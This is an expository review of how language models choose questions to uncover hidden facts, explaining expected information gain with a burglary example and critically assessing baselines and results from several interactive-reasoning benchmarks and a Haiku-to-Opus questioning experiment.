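# Question-Asking by Language Models: Does It Help Them Identify Hidden Facts?

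## Hidden facts, informative questions and fair comparisons

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Requests often leave out a fact that the right response depends on. For example, a patient might describe a cough but forget to mention a fever, or a customer might ask which phone plan is cheapest without naming the country. The model can answer at once with its best guess, or it can first ask questions of someone who knows the missing fact. Researchers study whether asking leads to the right answer more often, and how a model should choose its questions.

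Most of their experiments are structured like a guessing game. The *questioner*, the model under test, asks questions and then names the hidden fact. The *answerer* replies, and may be a person, a program, a judge who holds the solution or another model. In *BED-LLM*, which presents a method for choosing a model's questions, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) list medical diagnosis, troubleshooting, tutoring and automated surveys among the tasks outside games that need skilled questioning. They also observe that models that write a sensible single question often fail to adapt the next one to the replies they have already received.

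To conclude that asking questions helped a model, an experimenter needs a measure of how useful a question is and a fair estimate of how the model would have done without asking.

### Eight suspects

Suppose that one of eight people broke into an office, and the questioner has no reason to suspect any of them more than the others. The answerer knows who did it and always tells the truth, although real answerers sometimes don't. Each suspect is a *candidate*, a possible value of the hidden fact. The questioner's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the candidates at a given moment. In this example, each candidate starts with a probability of one eighth.

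*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a belief state. To compute it, multiply each candidate's probability p by log₂(1/p) and add up the results:

H(C) = Σ p(c) · log₂(1/p(c))

C stands for the culprit, and entropy is measured in bits. For N equally likely suspects, the entropy is log₂ N, so it is 3 bits for eight suspects, 2 for four, 1 for two and 0 for one. For the same number of suspects, the entropy is lower when some are more likely than others. If Anna, one of the eight, has half the probability and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.4 bits.

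Suppose four of the eight suspects are left-handed, and the questioner asks whether the culprit is left-handed. Either answer leaves four suspects, which reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2. This reduction is called the *realised information gain*, and here it is 1 bit. If the questioner instead asks "Is it Anna?", the gain depends on the answer. A "yes" removes all 3 bits, but it has only a one-in-eight chance. A "no" leaves seven suspects and 2.81 bits of uncertainty, so it removes only 0.19 bits.

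The questioner has to choose before it hears the reply. It can only work with an average over the possible replies, each weighted by its probability, and this average is the *expected information gain*, or EIG. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the statistical methods behind it, define it in just this way, as the expectation of the realised gain under the questioner's current beliefs. With A for the answer:

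EIG = H(C) − H(C | A)

The second term is the average entropy remaining after the answer. For "Is it Anna?" this is ⅛ × 0 + ⅞ × 2.81, or 2.46 bits. The expected gain is therefore 3 − 2.46, or about 0.54 bit, a little over half the gain from the question about left-handedness.

The averaging is necessary because a single reply can leave the questioner less certain than before. Suppose that earlier evidence had put Anna at 90 percent and split the remaining 10 percent equally among the other seven suspects, giving an entropy of about 0.75 bits. If the answerer says that it was not Anna, seven equally likely suspects remain and the entropy rises to 2.81 bits, a realised gain of about −2.06 bits. The question was still a good one because its expected gain was +0.47 bits, and expected gain is never negative.

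### The same quantity from the side of the answer

EIG has a second form, which exchanges the roles of the culprit and the answer:

EIG = H(A) − H(A | C)

H(A) is the questioner's uncertainty about what the reply will be. H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the reply that would remain, on average, if the questioner already knew the culprit. For the question about left-handedness, yes and no are equally likely, so H(A) is 1 bit. Knowing the culprit would settle the reply, so H(A | C) is 0 bits. The difference is 1 bit, as before.

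The two forms agree because of a piece of bookkeeping. Consider the total uncertainty about the pair, culprit and answer together. Someone could resolve it by learning the culprit first and then whatever is still open about the answer, or by learning the answer first and then whatever is still open about the culprit. The total is the same by either route:

H(C) + H(A | C) = H(A) + H(C | A)

For left-handedness this reads 3 + 0 = 1 + 2. Rearranging gives the two forms of EIG, 3 − 2 = 1 − 0. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the same result for each candidate. If Anna is left-handed, a "yes" doubles the probability that she is the culprit, from ⅛ to ¼. A "yes" is also twice as likely if she did it (probability 1) as it is overall (½). The base-2 logarithm of this factor of two is the 1 bit. Statisticians call this symmetrical quantity the *mutual information*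 between the culprit and the answer.

The second form is often easier to use, because a game may have thousands of candidates but only two possible replies, and uncertainty over two replies is easier to describe. Its second term also prevents useless questions from scoring well. The answer to "Would the culprit's next coin toss come up heads?" is wholly unpredictable, but knowing the culprit would not make it any more predictable, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero. Ambiguous questions lose part of their value in the same way. When the culprit's identity determines every reply, as it does for all the questions below, the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer.

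| Question | How the replies divide the eight suspects | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Is it Anna? | 1 / 7 | 0.54 bit |
| Does the culprit own a dog? | 2 / 6 | 0.81 bit |
| Is the culprit left-handed? | 4 / 4 | 1 bit |
| In which of four districts does the culprit live? | 2 / 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 bits |
| Who did it? | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 bits |

On average, a question can provide no more information than the entropy of its answer, which is at most log₂ k bits for an answer with k possible values. A yes/no question therefore provides at most 1 bit on average, and a questioner needs at least three such questions to guarantee finding the culprit among eight suspects. Halving the number of remaining suspects with each question takes exactly three. Asking about suspects one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average and seven at worst.

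A question with higher information gain does not always lead to more correct answers, as the example of the eight suspects shows. Suppose the questioner asks one yes/no question and then guesses. If it asks about left-handedness, it must choose among four suspects and is right 25 percent of the time. If it asks "Is it Anna?", it learns the answer for certain one time in eight and otherwise guesses among the other seven, so it is also right 25 percent of the time overall. With three questions, a questioner that halves the candidates each time is always right, while one that names suspects is right half the time. An experiment that allows one question and counts correct answers can therefore miss a real difference in the quality of questions, at least when the candidates are equally likely.

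The usual method for choosing questions over several turns is *greedy selection*, which means computing each available question's gain from the next answer alone, asking the best one, updating the beliefs and repeating. Rainforth and colleagues report that this usually works better than fixing all the questions in advance, since each choice can draw on the replies so far. But it can miss a question whose benefit comes only later. *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* (2019) tested both groups on a guessing game in which the best first question was of this kind, and both searched one step at a time.

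### Yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions

A question's format limits how much information one answer can provide. The answer to a four-option question can provide up to 2 bits, as much as two yes/no answers, while the answer to an open question is limited only by the entropy of the candidates. Five questions can therefore yield very different amounts of information in two experiments, so a comparison across formats should count bits, or at least possible replies.

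Experimenters accept the narrow formats because they are easy to score. They can compute the information gain of a yes/no question exactly from just a list of candidates and the right reply for each. *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024) did this with games of exactly eight candidates. A model marked each candidate "yes" or "no" for every question, and an even split scored 1. Some answers are unclear even in this format, such as the answer to "Is it living?" when the candidate is a dinosaur. Choudhury and colleagues similarly restricted their questioner to multiple-choice questions because a model's uncertainty is much simpler to quantify over a short list of replies than over free text.

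Open questions take far more work to study. In *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018) let 40 people type any question they liked about partly uncovered boards in a version of the game Battleship, where three ships lie hidden on a six-by-six grid. Of the 720 questions, the researchers discarded 13 percent as ambiguous or against the rules and another 3 percent as too awkward to model. To score the rest, they translated each question by hand into a small program that returns the answer for any given board, then ran it on the boards still possible, out of about 1.6 million. The open format produced a much richer set of questions. The best yielded well over 1 bit of information, and only 13 percent of those scored were of the simple "what is on this square?" type that earlier experiments had allowed.

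Open questions also invite *leakage*, in which the answerer gives away the solution. "Who did it?" ranks first in the table above, but asking it shows no skill at narrowing down the suspects. Rothe and colleagues therefore required each question to be answerable with a single word, number, truth value or coordinate, and they forbade joining questions with "and" or "or". The second rule matters for yes/no questions too. "Is it Anna, Ben, Carla or Dev?" splits eight suspects in half but requires no knowledge about them. The same problem reportedly ended a Polish word-guessing quiz show after two mathematicians on its panel began, in the 1960s, to ask where the word stood in the alphabet, halving the remaining words each time.

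An answerer that replies in full sentences may also give hints the questioner didn't ask for, which a fixed set of replies prevents. Choudhury and colleagues used a different model, or a separate copy of the questioner's model, as the answerer. It knew the hidden target but saw only the current question, not the questioner's instructions or the earlier turns. A direct guess at the target counted as one of the permitted questions, so the questioner could not make extra guesses.

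### Lindley, Twenty Questions and the study of human questioners

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956. Building on Claude Shannon's theory of information, he scored a scientific experiment by how much it could be expected to add to what the scientist already believed. He intended the method for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts that his original argument did not use decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions based on their consequences, and that Bernardo gave a decision-theoretic justification in 1979.

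Because of that origin, EIG values every bit equally, whether or not anyone can use it. Rothe and colleagues compare it with a second measure, *expected savings*, which counts how many mistakes the answer would help a player avoid when filling in the board. Asking how many squares the ships cover in total scores high on EIG but low on expected savings, because the total rules out many boards but helps little in colouring any particular square. Similarly, if the police only need to know whether Anna can go home, "Is it Anna?" is the best question available, whatever its EIG in the table. EIG also ranks that question best if its target is changed from "who did it" to "did Anna do it". Rainforth and colleagues note that EIG can be applied to almost any quantity of interest, so experimenters have to specify which one they mean.

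The standard test is based on the game Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of something and the others have twenty yes/no questions to find out what it is. If every question ruled out half of the remaining candidates, twenty questions would be enough to identify one item among 2²⁰, or a little over a million. The game suits experimenters because the target is definite, the replies are short and success is easy to judge.

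Psychologists have used the twenty questions game since the 1960s, mostly by having a child find the chosen picture in an array. They first sorted the questions into two types. A *hypothesis-scanning* question names one object ("Is it the apple?"), and a *constraint-seeking* question asks about a feature that several objects share ("Is it a fruit?"). *How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which about 95 percent of preschoolers' questions and 83 percent of second graders' were hypothesis-scanning. Other work found that by fifth grade, 80 percent of questions were constraint-seeking.

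Sorting questions by type proved too crude. A question about a feature may divide the candidates poorly, and naming one object is sometimes the best choice. Suppose Anna has half the probability and seven other suspects share the rest equally. Asking "Is it Anna?" gains one bit of information, while a question that separates Anna and three others from the remaining four gains 0.86. Ruggeri and colleagues note that seven-year-olds do ask more scanning questions when one candidate stands out. Researchers therefore moved to information gain, which takes the actual probabilities into account. Luck can also distort results, since a child who happens to name the right object first looks very skilled. Ruggeri and colleagues removed luck from their experiment by answering "no" to every question until one possibility was left.

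By this measure, people are decent but far from perfect questioners. In the Battleship study, participants rarely came up with the best questions but strongly preferred them when shown a list. In *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis (2025) take this as a sign that the main difficulty may be thinking of the question, and they found that children and adults make this easier by reusing and recombining earlier questions. Children showed a different weakness in *Sources of developmental change in the efficiency of information*. They kept asking when only one candidate remained, so their extra questions gave them no information. People may therefore ask many questions either because their questions are poor or because they don't know when to stop.

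Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2018), in *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry*, doubt that the theory covers all of human curiosity, because it presupposes a set of explicit candidates and people often start asking questions before they have one. The objection also matters for language models. The suspects are given as a list, but someone has to write down the possible causes of a cough, or have a model estimate them, before any gain can be computed.

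Language models have played the same game as the children and shown some of the same faults. In the eight-candidate games of Mazzaccara and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small model from 2023, needed about seven questions in the games it won, although three are enough. Its questions in those games gained an average of 0.29 to 0.35 bits of information, depending on the set of objects. Naming a new candidate each time would gain at least 0.54 bits per question, so many of the model's questions must have been nearly redundant.

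Mazzaccara and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume the questioner treats all candidates as equally likely and keeps track of every exclusion. A language model may do neither. For example, an answer can rule out four suspects while the model still treats one of them as a candidate.

### What asking has to beat

Suppose a model allowed to ask questions names the culprit in 60 percent of games. The obvious comparison is *direct answering*, in which the same model gets the same initial information but must answer without asking questions. This shows how much of the model's success it could have achieved with its first guess. With eight equally likely suspects, it would be right 12.5 percent of the time. In realistic tasks the figure is often much higher, because some answers are common and the opening request contains clues. Choudhury and colleagues build this comparison into the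 game by recording the questioner's best guess at turn zero, before it asks anything, and again after each reply.

*Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison before today's chatbots existed. Its system matched a user's description to a help page or a bird species, choosing yes/no and multiple-choice questions by information gain. In simulated conversations, one question improved accuracy by 40 percent for help pages and 65 percent for birds compared with a version that could not interact, and up to five turns more than doubled it. The comparison was nearly enough to show that the replies caused the gain, because the system revised its probabilities by a fixed formula, which leaves the replies as the only plausible source.

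A modern language model is harder to judge because asking questions also gives it more computation. Each piece of text it writes becomes input for the next, so a model that writes "Did the culprit have a key?" has begun to analyse the case before anyone replies. The *self-answering control* isolates this effect by having the model ask the same kind of questions but answer them itself, which gives it the extra computation without any outside information. If asking scores 20 points higher than direct answering and self-answering scores 15 points higher, the real replies account for only about 5 points.

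The expected result of this control depends on why the fact is hidden. The burglary is an *underspecified problem*, one whose given information leaves more than one answer possible. Asking itself questions cannot raise the model's accuracy above 12.5 percent there, because nothing it writes depends on who broke in. In a hard mathematical problem, the statement already determines the answer but the model has not worked it out, so asking itself questions may well help it do so. The control can also make the real answerer look more useful than it was, because a model that relies on its own invented replies can do worse than if it had answered directly.

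*Repeated sampling at equal computation* addresses the same concern. The model answers the original question many times, until it has used as much computation as the asking condition did, and the experimenter takes its most frequent answer. If asking still gives better results, extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. The experimenter must score only one final answer, because eight different guesses among eight suspects always include the culprit. Questions can also serve as extra guesses. With eight suspects, a model that asks "Is it Anna?", "Is it Ben?" and "Is it Carla?" and then names a fourth suspect if all three are wrong has had four guesses, so it succeeds in 50 percent of games without any strategy. If the answerer confirms or rejects guesses, the comparison model should have the same number of guesses checked.

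To tell whether a model failed because it asked poor questions or because it reasoned badly from good replies, experimenters give it all the facts at the start and let it answer. Its accuracy in this condition is a practical ceiling on what it could achieve by asking. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time when it answers directly, 50 percent after asking and 80 percent with all the facts. Asking has then produced half of the improvement that full information would. Better questions could not gain the last 20 points, because the model gets those cases wrong even with all the facts. Experimenters can also check whether the replies the model collected determine a unique answer, regardless of the answer it gave.

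A similar problem arises in psychological research on children's questions. *What makes this a wug?* points out that children in these experiments usually get an answer, and that the same information might have helped them just as much if they hadn't asked. Researchers can easily test this with a model by giving a fresh copy the finished list of questions and replies and checking whether it does as well as the copy that asked.

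The last comparison is with *unguided questions*. The questioner, the answerer and the number of turns stay the same, but the model chooses its questions without a selection rule. If a method that picks questions by information gain does no better, any benefit comes from asking questions at all. Choudhury and colleagues include such a condition, in which they simply prompt the model for an informative next question. In another, the model first reasons in writing about what it has learned and what would help most, which tests whether more reasoning could replace calculating information gain. A guided method may also benefit from its preparatory work, such as drawing up a varied list of possible questions, so they added a version in which the model sees the same list and picks the question it judges best.

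## Puzzles and hard mathematics with a judge who answers yes or no

Many hidden facts, such as the reason behind a strange event or the key step in a proof, don't come with a list of possible answers like the eight suspects. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on tasks of this kind: puzzling stories, hard mathematics and the reconstruction of a web page. In each task, a second model, the *judge*, can see the solution, replies to questions and marks final answers.

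The six models are Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini-3-flash, GPT-5-mini, Kimi-k2, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-max. All date from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared, so the differences between conditions matter more than the absolute scores.

### Stories with a hidden explanation

A *situation puzzle* is a short story that makes no sense until the listener learns a missing fact. In one of the 46 puzzles, a rude schoolchild knocks a man over and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The child had threatened him by asking which class he was in, and the man, who was nearly 30, was pleased to look so young.

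The questioner has 20 rounds and uses each one to ask a question or give a final answer. If a final answer is wrong, the game continues with the next round. The judge replies to a question with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". "Both" means that the question mixes true and false parts, and "irrelevant" means that it has no bearing on the explanation. Nobody can compute the expected gain of a question, because the possible explanations can't all be listed.

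When the models had to explain the story without asking questions first, all six failed on every puzzle. When they could ask questions, Gemini-3-flash solved 30.4 percent (14 puzzles), GPT-5-mini 17.4 percent (8) and Qwen3-max 4.3 percent (2).

The zero scores are largely a result of how the puzzles were chosen. Expert puzzle-solvers kept only stories that leave the explanation open, so direct answering was bound to do badly. The scores confirm that this filter worked and make it unlikely that the models had memorised the solutions. They don't measure how often a model needs to ask questions in ordinary use, where many requests have an obvious answer.

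The two conditions also differ in the number of guesses allowed. Direct answering allowed one guess, while the interactive game allowed up to 20, each marked right or wrong. In a sample game from Yue and colleagues, the narrator shared a bed with two older brothers, and after one died of illness, the narrator killed the other. The questioner worked out in 16 questions that the narrator could no longer sleep without a brother on each side. It then answered that he had moved the body to the empty side, which the judge marked incorrect. With only one guess, it would have lost at that point, but after two more questions it learned that he had cut the body in half, and it won in the last round.

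A better comparison would let the model submit 20 explanations in a row and be told only "incorrect" after each failure. Blind guessing would probably solve few of these stories, so most of Gemini-3-flash's gain would likely remain. For Qwen3-max, the difference between solving none and two of the 46 puzzles could easily be chance. Even Gemini-3-flash's true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 45 percent, because the sample is so small.

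More rounds helped only some models. Gemini-3-flash solved 17.4 percent with five rounds, more than half its rate with 20. DeepSeek-v3.2 rose from 4.3 percent with five rounds to 15.2 percent with 20, while Kimi-k2 and Qwen3-max stayed low throughout. Yue and colleagues infer that extra rounds help only models that can turn terse replies into better hypotheses. That is plausible, but the success rate alone can't show whether the weaker models failed at asking questions or at using the replies.

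### Hard mathematics against repeated sampling

In mathematics, where extra thinking alone may find the answer, Yue and colleagues compared asking questions with repeated sampling. They used 52 problems that mathematicians selected from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert-written questions. The questioner again had 20 rounds and could either submit a solution or ask whether an intermediate claim, such as a lemma or an equation it had derived, was valid. The judge had both the final answer and a reference derivation.

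Their form of repeated sampling was *pass@k*, in which the model writes k complete solutions independently and succeeds if at least one is right. To choose k, the researchers measured computation in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. For each model they took the whole number k that minimises

| k · E[T₁] − E[T_int] |

where T₁ is the number of tokens in one complete solution and T_int the number the questioner uses in one interactive run. For example, GPT-5-mini used 479 tokens per interactive run and 244 per solution, a ratio of 1.96, so it got two attempts.

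| Model | Accuracy with the judge | Tokens per interactive run | Tokens per full solution | Matched k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 76.9% | 279 | 209 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.1% | 479 | 244 | 2 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 59.6–69.2%, depending on the judge | 3,750 | 687 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 48.1% | 6,608 | 1,741 | 4 |
| Qwen3-max | 46.2% | 15,803 | 1,992 | 8 |
| Kimi-k2 | 34.6% | 3,430 | 1,702 | 2 |

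Yue and colleagues describe the accuracy of repeated sampling as "roughly 20%-50% lower". Without the judge, Grok-4.1-fast would score between 27 and 57 percent if they mean percentage points, or between 38 and 62 percent if they mean a proportion. The gap is large either way, and they conclude that repeated sampling can underestimate a model's capabilities.

The token budgets are only roughly matched. Grok-4.1-fast's ratio was 1.34, which rounds to one attempt, so its interactive runs used about a third more tokens than the baseline. The token counts are also surprisingly low, such as 244 for a full attempt at one of these problems by GPT-5-mini, which normally reasons in hidden text before it replies. If the counts leave out hidden reasoning, the interactive condition had a much larger advantage in computation, because the model could reason again before each question.

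A more serious difficulty is that the judge knows the solution, so its answers can confirm key steps for the model. In another sample game, the problem starts with a list of n different whole numbers between −k and k, where n is odd. Each day, a player replaces two numbers x and y with x + y and −x − y. The task is to count the starting lists that cannot become all zeros after n days. The model proposed four conjectures about which lists work, meaning that they can become all zeros, and the judge rejected all four. The judge then confirmed that a list of positive numbers never works. Next the model asked whether a list works exactly when it contains a zero or a pair of opposite numbers, and the judge said yes. That was the central lemma, and counting the remaining lists took one line.

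The model deserves credit for thinking of the right conjecture, but it never proved it, and the proof is the hard part of the reference solution. A model working alone would have had to prove the conjecture or rely on it without proof. In pass@k, unlike with the judge, outside information comes only at the end, when someone checks whether any of the k final answers is right.

Counting the judge's tokens would therefore not make the comparison fair. The judge replies in single words, and even if the experimenters also counted the tokens it uses to reread the problem and derivation every round, the baseline would only gain some more attempts, which are no substitute for the judge's access to the solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their budget leaves out the judge's cost and delay, but the result depends more on that access than on either omission. In practice, someone who already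 has a full derivation has little need for a model to find the answer, except perhaps in teaching.

The yes/no format could also leak the answer. One sample problem asks for the length of the longest message that fits a certain code on a page of 10,000 characters. The answer is a whole number no greater than 10,000, so 14 questions of the form "Is it more than 5,000?" would find it without any mathematics. The rule that questions must concern intermediate claims may be meant to prevent this, but a bound on the answer is a common intermediate claim. The printed game does not include this kind of questioning.

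The researchers checked whether the results depended on which model acted as judge. With different judges, Gemini-3-flash scored between 59.6 and 69.2 percent, DeepSeek-v3.2 between 34.6 and 48.1, and Kimi-k2 between 32.7 and 38.5. Gemini-3-flash came first with every judge, but DeepSeek-v3.2's score varied by 13.5 points, or seven problems, even though the questioner stayed the same. Every judge had the solution, so this test cannot measure how much of the gain came from that knowledge. Using a judge without the solution would measure it, as would the self-answering control.

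The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that models can break a hard problem into claims worth checking and use one-word verdicts. They differ widely in how well they do this. With the same judge, Grok-4.1-fast solved more than twice as many problems as Kimi-k2.

### Rebuilding a web page from yes/no replies

The third task gave the models much less help. The questioner received a short, deliberately incomplete description of a web page and had to write code to reproduce the page. In each of 20 rounds, it wrote a full version of the page and asked one question about a possible change, and the judge compared the result with a screenshot of the target. A judge scored the final page on layout, components, style, text and polish.

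All six models scored slightly higher than in a single round. Grok-4.1-fast gained the most, rising from 53.19 to 57.12. GPT-5-mini rose from 54.57 to 57.62, and Kimi-k2 rose only from 48.88 to 49.03. The replies may not account for all of these gains, because the interactive condition also gave the models 20 chances to revise their code. Testing the models with revisions but no replies would separate the two effects.

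The questions in a printed example help explain why the gains were small. Like the children who tended to name single objects, the model asked about one element at a time, such as a "Join" button or a list of moderators, and the answer was "no" 14 times out of 20. A web page has far more details than 20 such questions can cover. The choice of judge affected the score more than the questions did. When a different model wrote the description and judged the page, Grok-4.1-fast's score fell from about 57 to 31.

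### Detective cases, stories and four-digit numbers

In *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) built AR-Bench, a test that also measures what the questioner learns during the game. It has 6,040 puzzles: 500 detective cases, 500 situation puzzles and 5,040 number-guessing games. They kept 100 of each for testing and used the rest for training. The questioner has 25 rounds. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, plays the suspects in the detective cases and judges the situation puzzles, while a simple program answers in the number-guessing games.

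GPT-4o, then a leading model, named the murderer in 54 percent of the detective cases and found the number in 35 percent of the number games. Its explanations of the situation puzzles scored 63 out of 100 for similarity to the true ones. In a small trial, undergraduates scored 80 percent on the detective cases, 100 percent on the number games and 67 out of 100 on the situation puzzles.

These three figures need different baselines. A detective case has five suspects, so a random choice is right 20 percent of the time. A direct guess could do better, because the opening description may contain clues. In the sample case, the description mentions a long-standing rivalry between the victim and the suspect who turns out to be the murderer.

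The similarity score for the stories is a poor measure because it counts the text characters that the model's explanation shares with the true one. As Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) point out in *BALAR*, the true explanation's characters in random order would get a perfect score. Llama-3.1-70B matched the students' score of 67 when given a few worked examples, but this may reflect the wording of its explanations more than their correctness.

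The number game gives the clearest evidence. The secret number has four different digits, so there are 5,040 candidates, or 12.3 bits of uncertainty. After each guess, a program reports without error how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but misplaced. There are 14 possible replies, which give at most 3.8 bits on average, so no strategy can guarantee finding the number in fewer than four guesses. GPT-4o had 25 guesses and failed in almost two thirds of the games. In 61 percent of these failures, it misread the feedback.

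For the detective cases and stories, Zhou and colleagues also wrote a set of key questions whose answers together give the full truth. Their *process score* is the share of these questions that can be answered from the dialogue so far. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o's process score was 51 percent in the detective cases and 44 percent in the stories. Across models and tasks, the score rose by an average of 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10, but only 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25. Giving Llama-3.1-70B 100 rounds raised its success rate in the number game from 8 to 18 percent but did not improve its results on the other two tasks.

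The number game has a different process score, which measures how close a guess is to the secret. This score is a weak guide to the quality of the question. A guess that shares no digits with the secret scores zero, but it cuts the candidates from 5,040 to 360, which yields 3.8 bits of information.

In another experiment, several models read finished dialogues by Llama-3.1-70B and only had to draw the conclusion. GPT-4o found 8 percent of the secret numbers this way, compared with 35 percent when it made its own guesses, so its advantage in this game came mostly from choosing better guesses. In the stories, how well a model used the replies also mattered, since Llama-3.1-8B scored 34 for similarity and GPT-4o scored 50 from the same dialogues.

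Some failures may result from wrong answers by the judge, Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 96 percent of 200 hand-checked story questions correctly. At that rate, a full-length game of 25 questions would contain one wrong reply on average. If the errors are independent, about 64 percent of such games contain at least one.

### What search and training added

Zhou and colleagues then tried to improve the questioner. One method gave it worked examples. Another used a search: the model proposed three questions each round and kept the one that a scoring rule ranked highest. They also trained models on questions that had raised the process score (*fine-tuning*), or trained them to prefer those questions to ones that had not (*preference training*). The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the process score after 25 rounds in brackets.

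| Method | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Number guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 31 (43.0) | 43 (28.6) | 0 (28.6) |
| Worked examples | 32 (43.5) | 55 (29.4) | 0 (29.1) |
| Search | 45 (43.8) | 53 (24.0) | 2 (45.5) |
| Fine-tuning | 62 (34.8) | 39 (14.5) | 0 (42.6) |
| Preference training | 39 (37.3) | 40 (15.6) | 1 (48.0) |

The final scores and the process scores often move in opposite directions. Fine-tuning doubled the model's accuracy on detective cases, but the model uncovered fewer of the key facts. It may have concentrated on the facts needed to identify the murderer rather than the whole story. It may also have learned patterns in the cases, which all came from the same automatic process. Either way, the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the model gathered more information.

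The search had a questionable scoring rule. For the stories, it preferred questions answered "yes" to those answered "no", and "no" to "unknown". But a reply is more informative the less the questioner expected it, so a "no" can be more informative than a "yes". The rule also depends on the reply, so the search apparently tried several questions on the judge before keeping one. If so, it gained little in most cases despite having more outside information than the plain prompt. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, search raised number guessing from 8 to 14 percent, left the detective cases at 40 and lowered the story score from 54 to 52.

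### Results from newer models

Newer models have largely solved the number game. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which both reason at length before they reply, on adapted versions of the AR-Bench tasks. They found 95 and 91 percent of the numbers, respectively, but scored only 39 and 49 for character similarity on the stories. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a model can list and eliminate candidates in the number game but not in an open-ended story.

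That explanation fits the theory, but the flawed similarity score weakens the evidence for it. After training by trial and error, the small model Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 42 to as high as 85 on the stories, well above the students' 67 on the original test. The model had probably learned, in part, how the reference explanations are worded.

Echarghaoui and colleagues replaced character similarity with a test of whether the two explanations mean the same thing. Their method, which chooses questions by information gain, solved 52 percent of the stories and 46 percent of the detective cases with Qwen2.5-32B. With QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained to reason, it solved 71 and 51 percent. So reasoning appears to help with open-ended stories too, at least when a separate procedure picks the questions.

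A newer test, the Active Probing Benchmark, is still difficult for the models tested. In *Query Your Way Out*, Cheng, Yang and Xu (2026) hid 960 specialised concepts from fields such as medicine, physics and philosophy, and gave each model 15 multiple-choice questions to identify each concept. GPT-5 scored highest, at 33.4 percent. A model wins as soon as the hidden concept appears among the options it offers, so each question can include several guesses. The concepts are also deliberately obscure, and a model that has never learned about a rare disease cannot name it, however good its questions are. Showing the models each reference article with the name removed would reveal how many of the concepts they could identify.

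## Ten yes/no questions to a stronger model, and questions to an equal one

In a complete mathematics problem, the hidden fact is the solution, which the model could in principle work out alone, unlike the answer to the office burglary. If a model asks questions about such a problem and then gets it right, the replies may have helped, but so may a second look at its own work.

Two experiments from 2026 help distinguish between these explanations. In one, a small model questioned a much stronger one, and in the other, a model mostly questioned a copy of itself.

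### A draft, ten questions and a revision

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) paired two models Anthropic released in late 2025, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much larger Claude Opus 4.5. They were looking for ways to protect AI models from theft. A company can cap the data that leaves its data centre, and the cap can be lower if useful responses take up less data. They therefore tested how much of Opus's ability Haiku could gain from ten one-bit replies.

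The procedure has four steps:

1. Haiku solves the problem alone.
2. Haiku writes ten yes/no questions about its solution, such as whether a particular step is correct.
3. Opus answers each question with "yes" or "no".
4. Haiku reads the replies and writes a final answer.

In the main version, Haiku writes all ten questions before it sees any reply, so it cannot follow up on a surprising "no".

The researchers used eight sets of problems, and classed five as easier and three as harder. The easier sets were GSM8K (school word problems), the algebra, geometry and number theory sections of MATH (competition mathematics), and GPQA (multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science). The harder sets were MBPP (short programming tasks), AIME (an American school competition) and Humanity's Last Exam.

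Haiku, Opus and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 first tried every problem once. The main results concern the 557 problems that Haiku got wrong and at least one of the stronger models got right, since these are the cases where a stronger model had something to pass on. The *recovery rate* is the share of such problems that Haiku answers correctly after the exchange:

recovery rate = problems Haiku gets right after the exchange / problems Haiku first got wrong

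On the easier sets the recovery rate was between 23 and 72 percent, and on the harder ones between 7 and 38 percent.

### Haiku answering its own questions

Haiku's first failure on each of these problems came from a single run, so it would have solved some of them on a second attempt anyway. Asking ten questions also gives it extra computation. To measure both effects, Rinberg and colleagues ran the self-answering control, in which Haiku answers its own questions. They also ran a version in which Opus both writes and answers the questions.

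| Problem set | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers | Opus asks and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| MATH algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| MATH geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| MATH number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | 63.9% |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 31.1% |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | 51.5% |
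| Humanity's Last Exam | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | 13.1% |

Very little of the headline result depends on Opus. The 72 percent comes from number theory, a set of only 12 problems, where Haiku reached 67 percent in the control by answering its own questions. The results with Opus were also close to the control on the other sets, at 23 percent compared with 19 on GSM8K, 38 compared with 36 on MBPP, and 7 compared with 11 on AIME, where the control did better.

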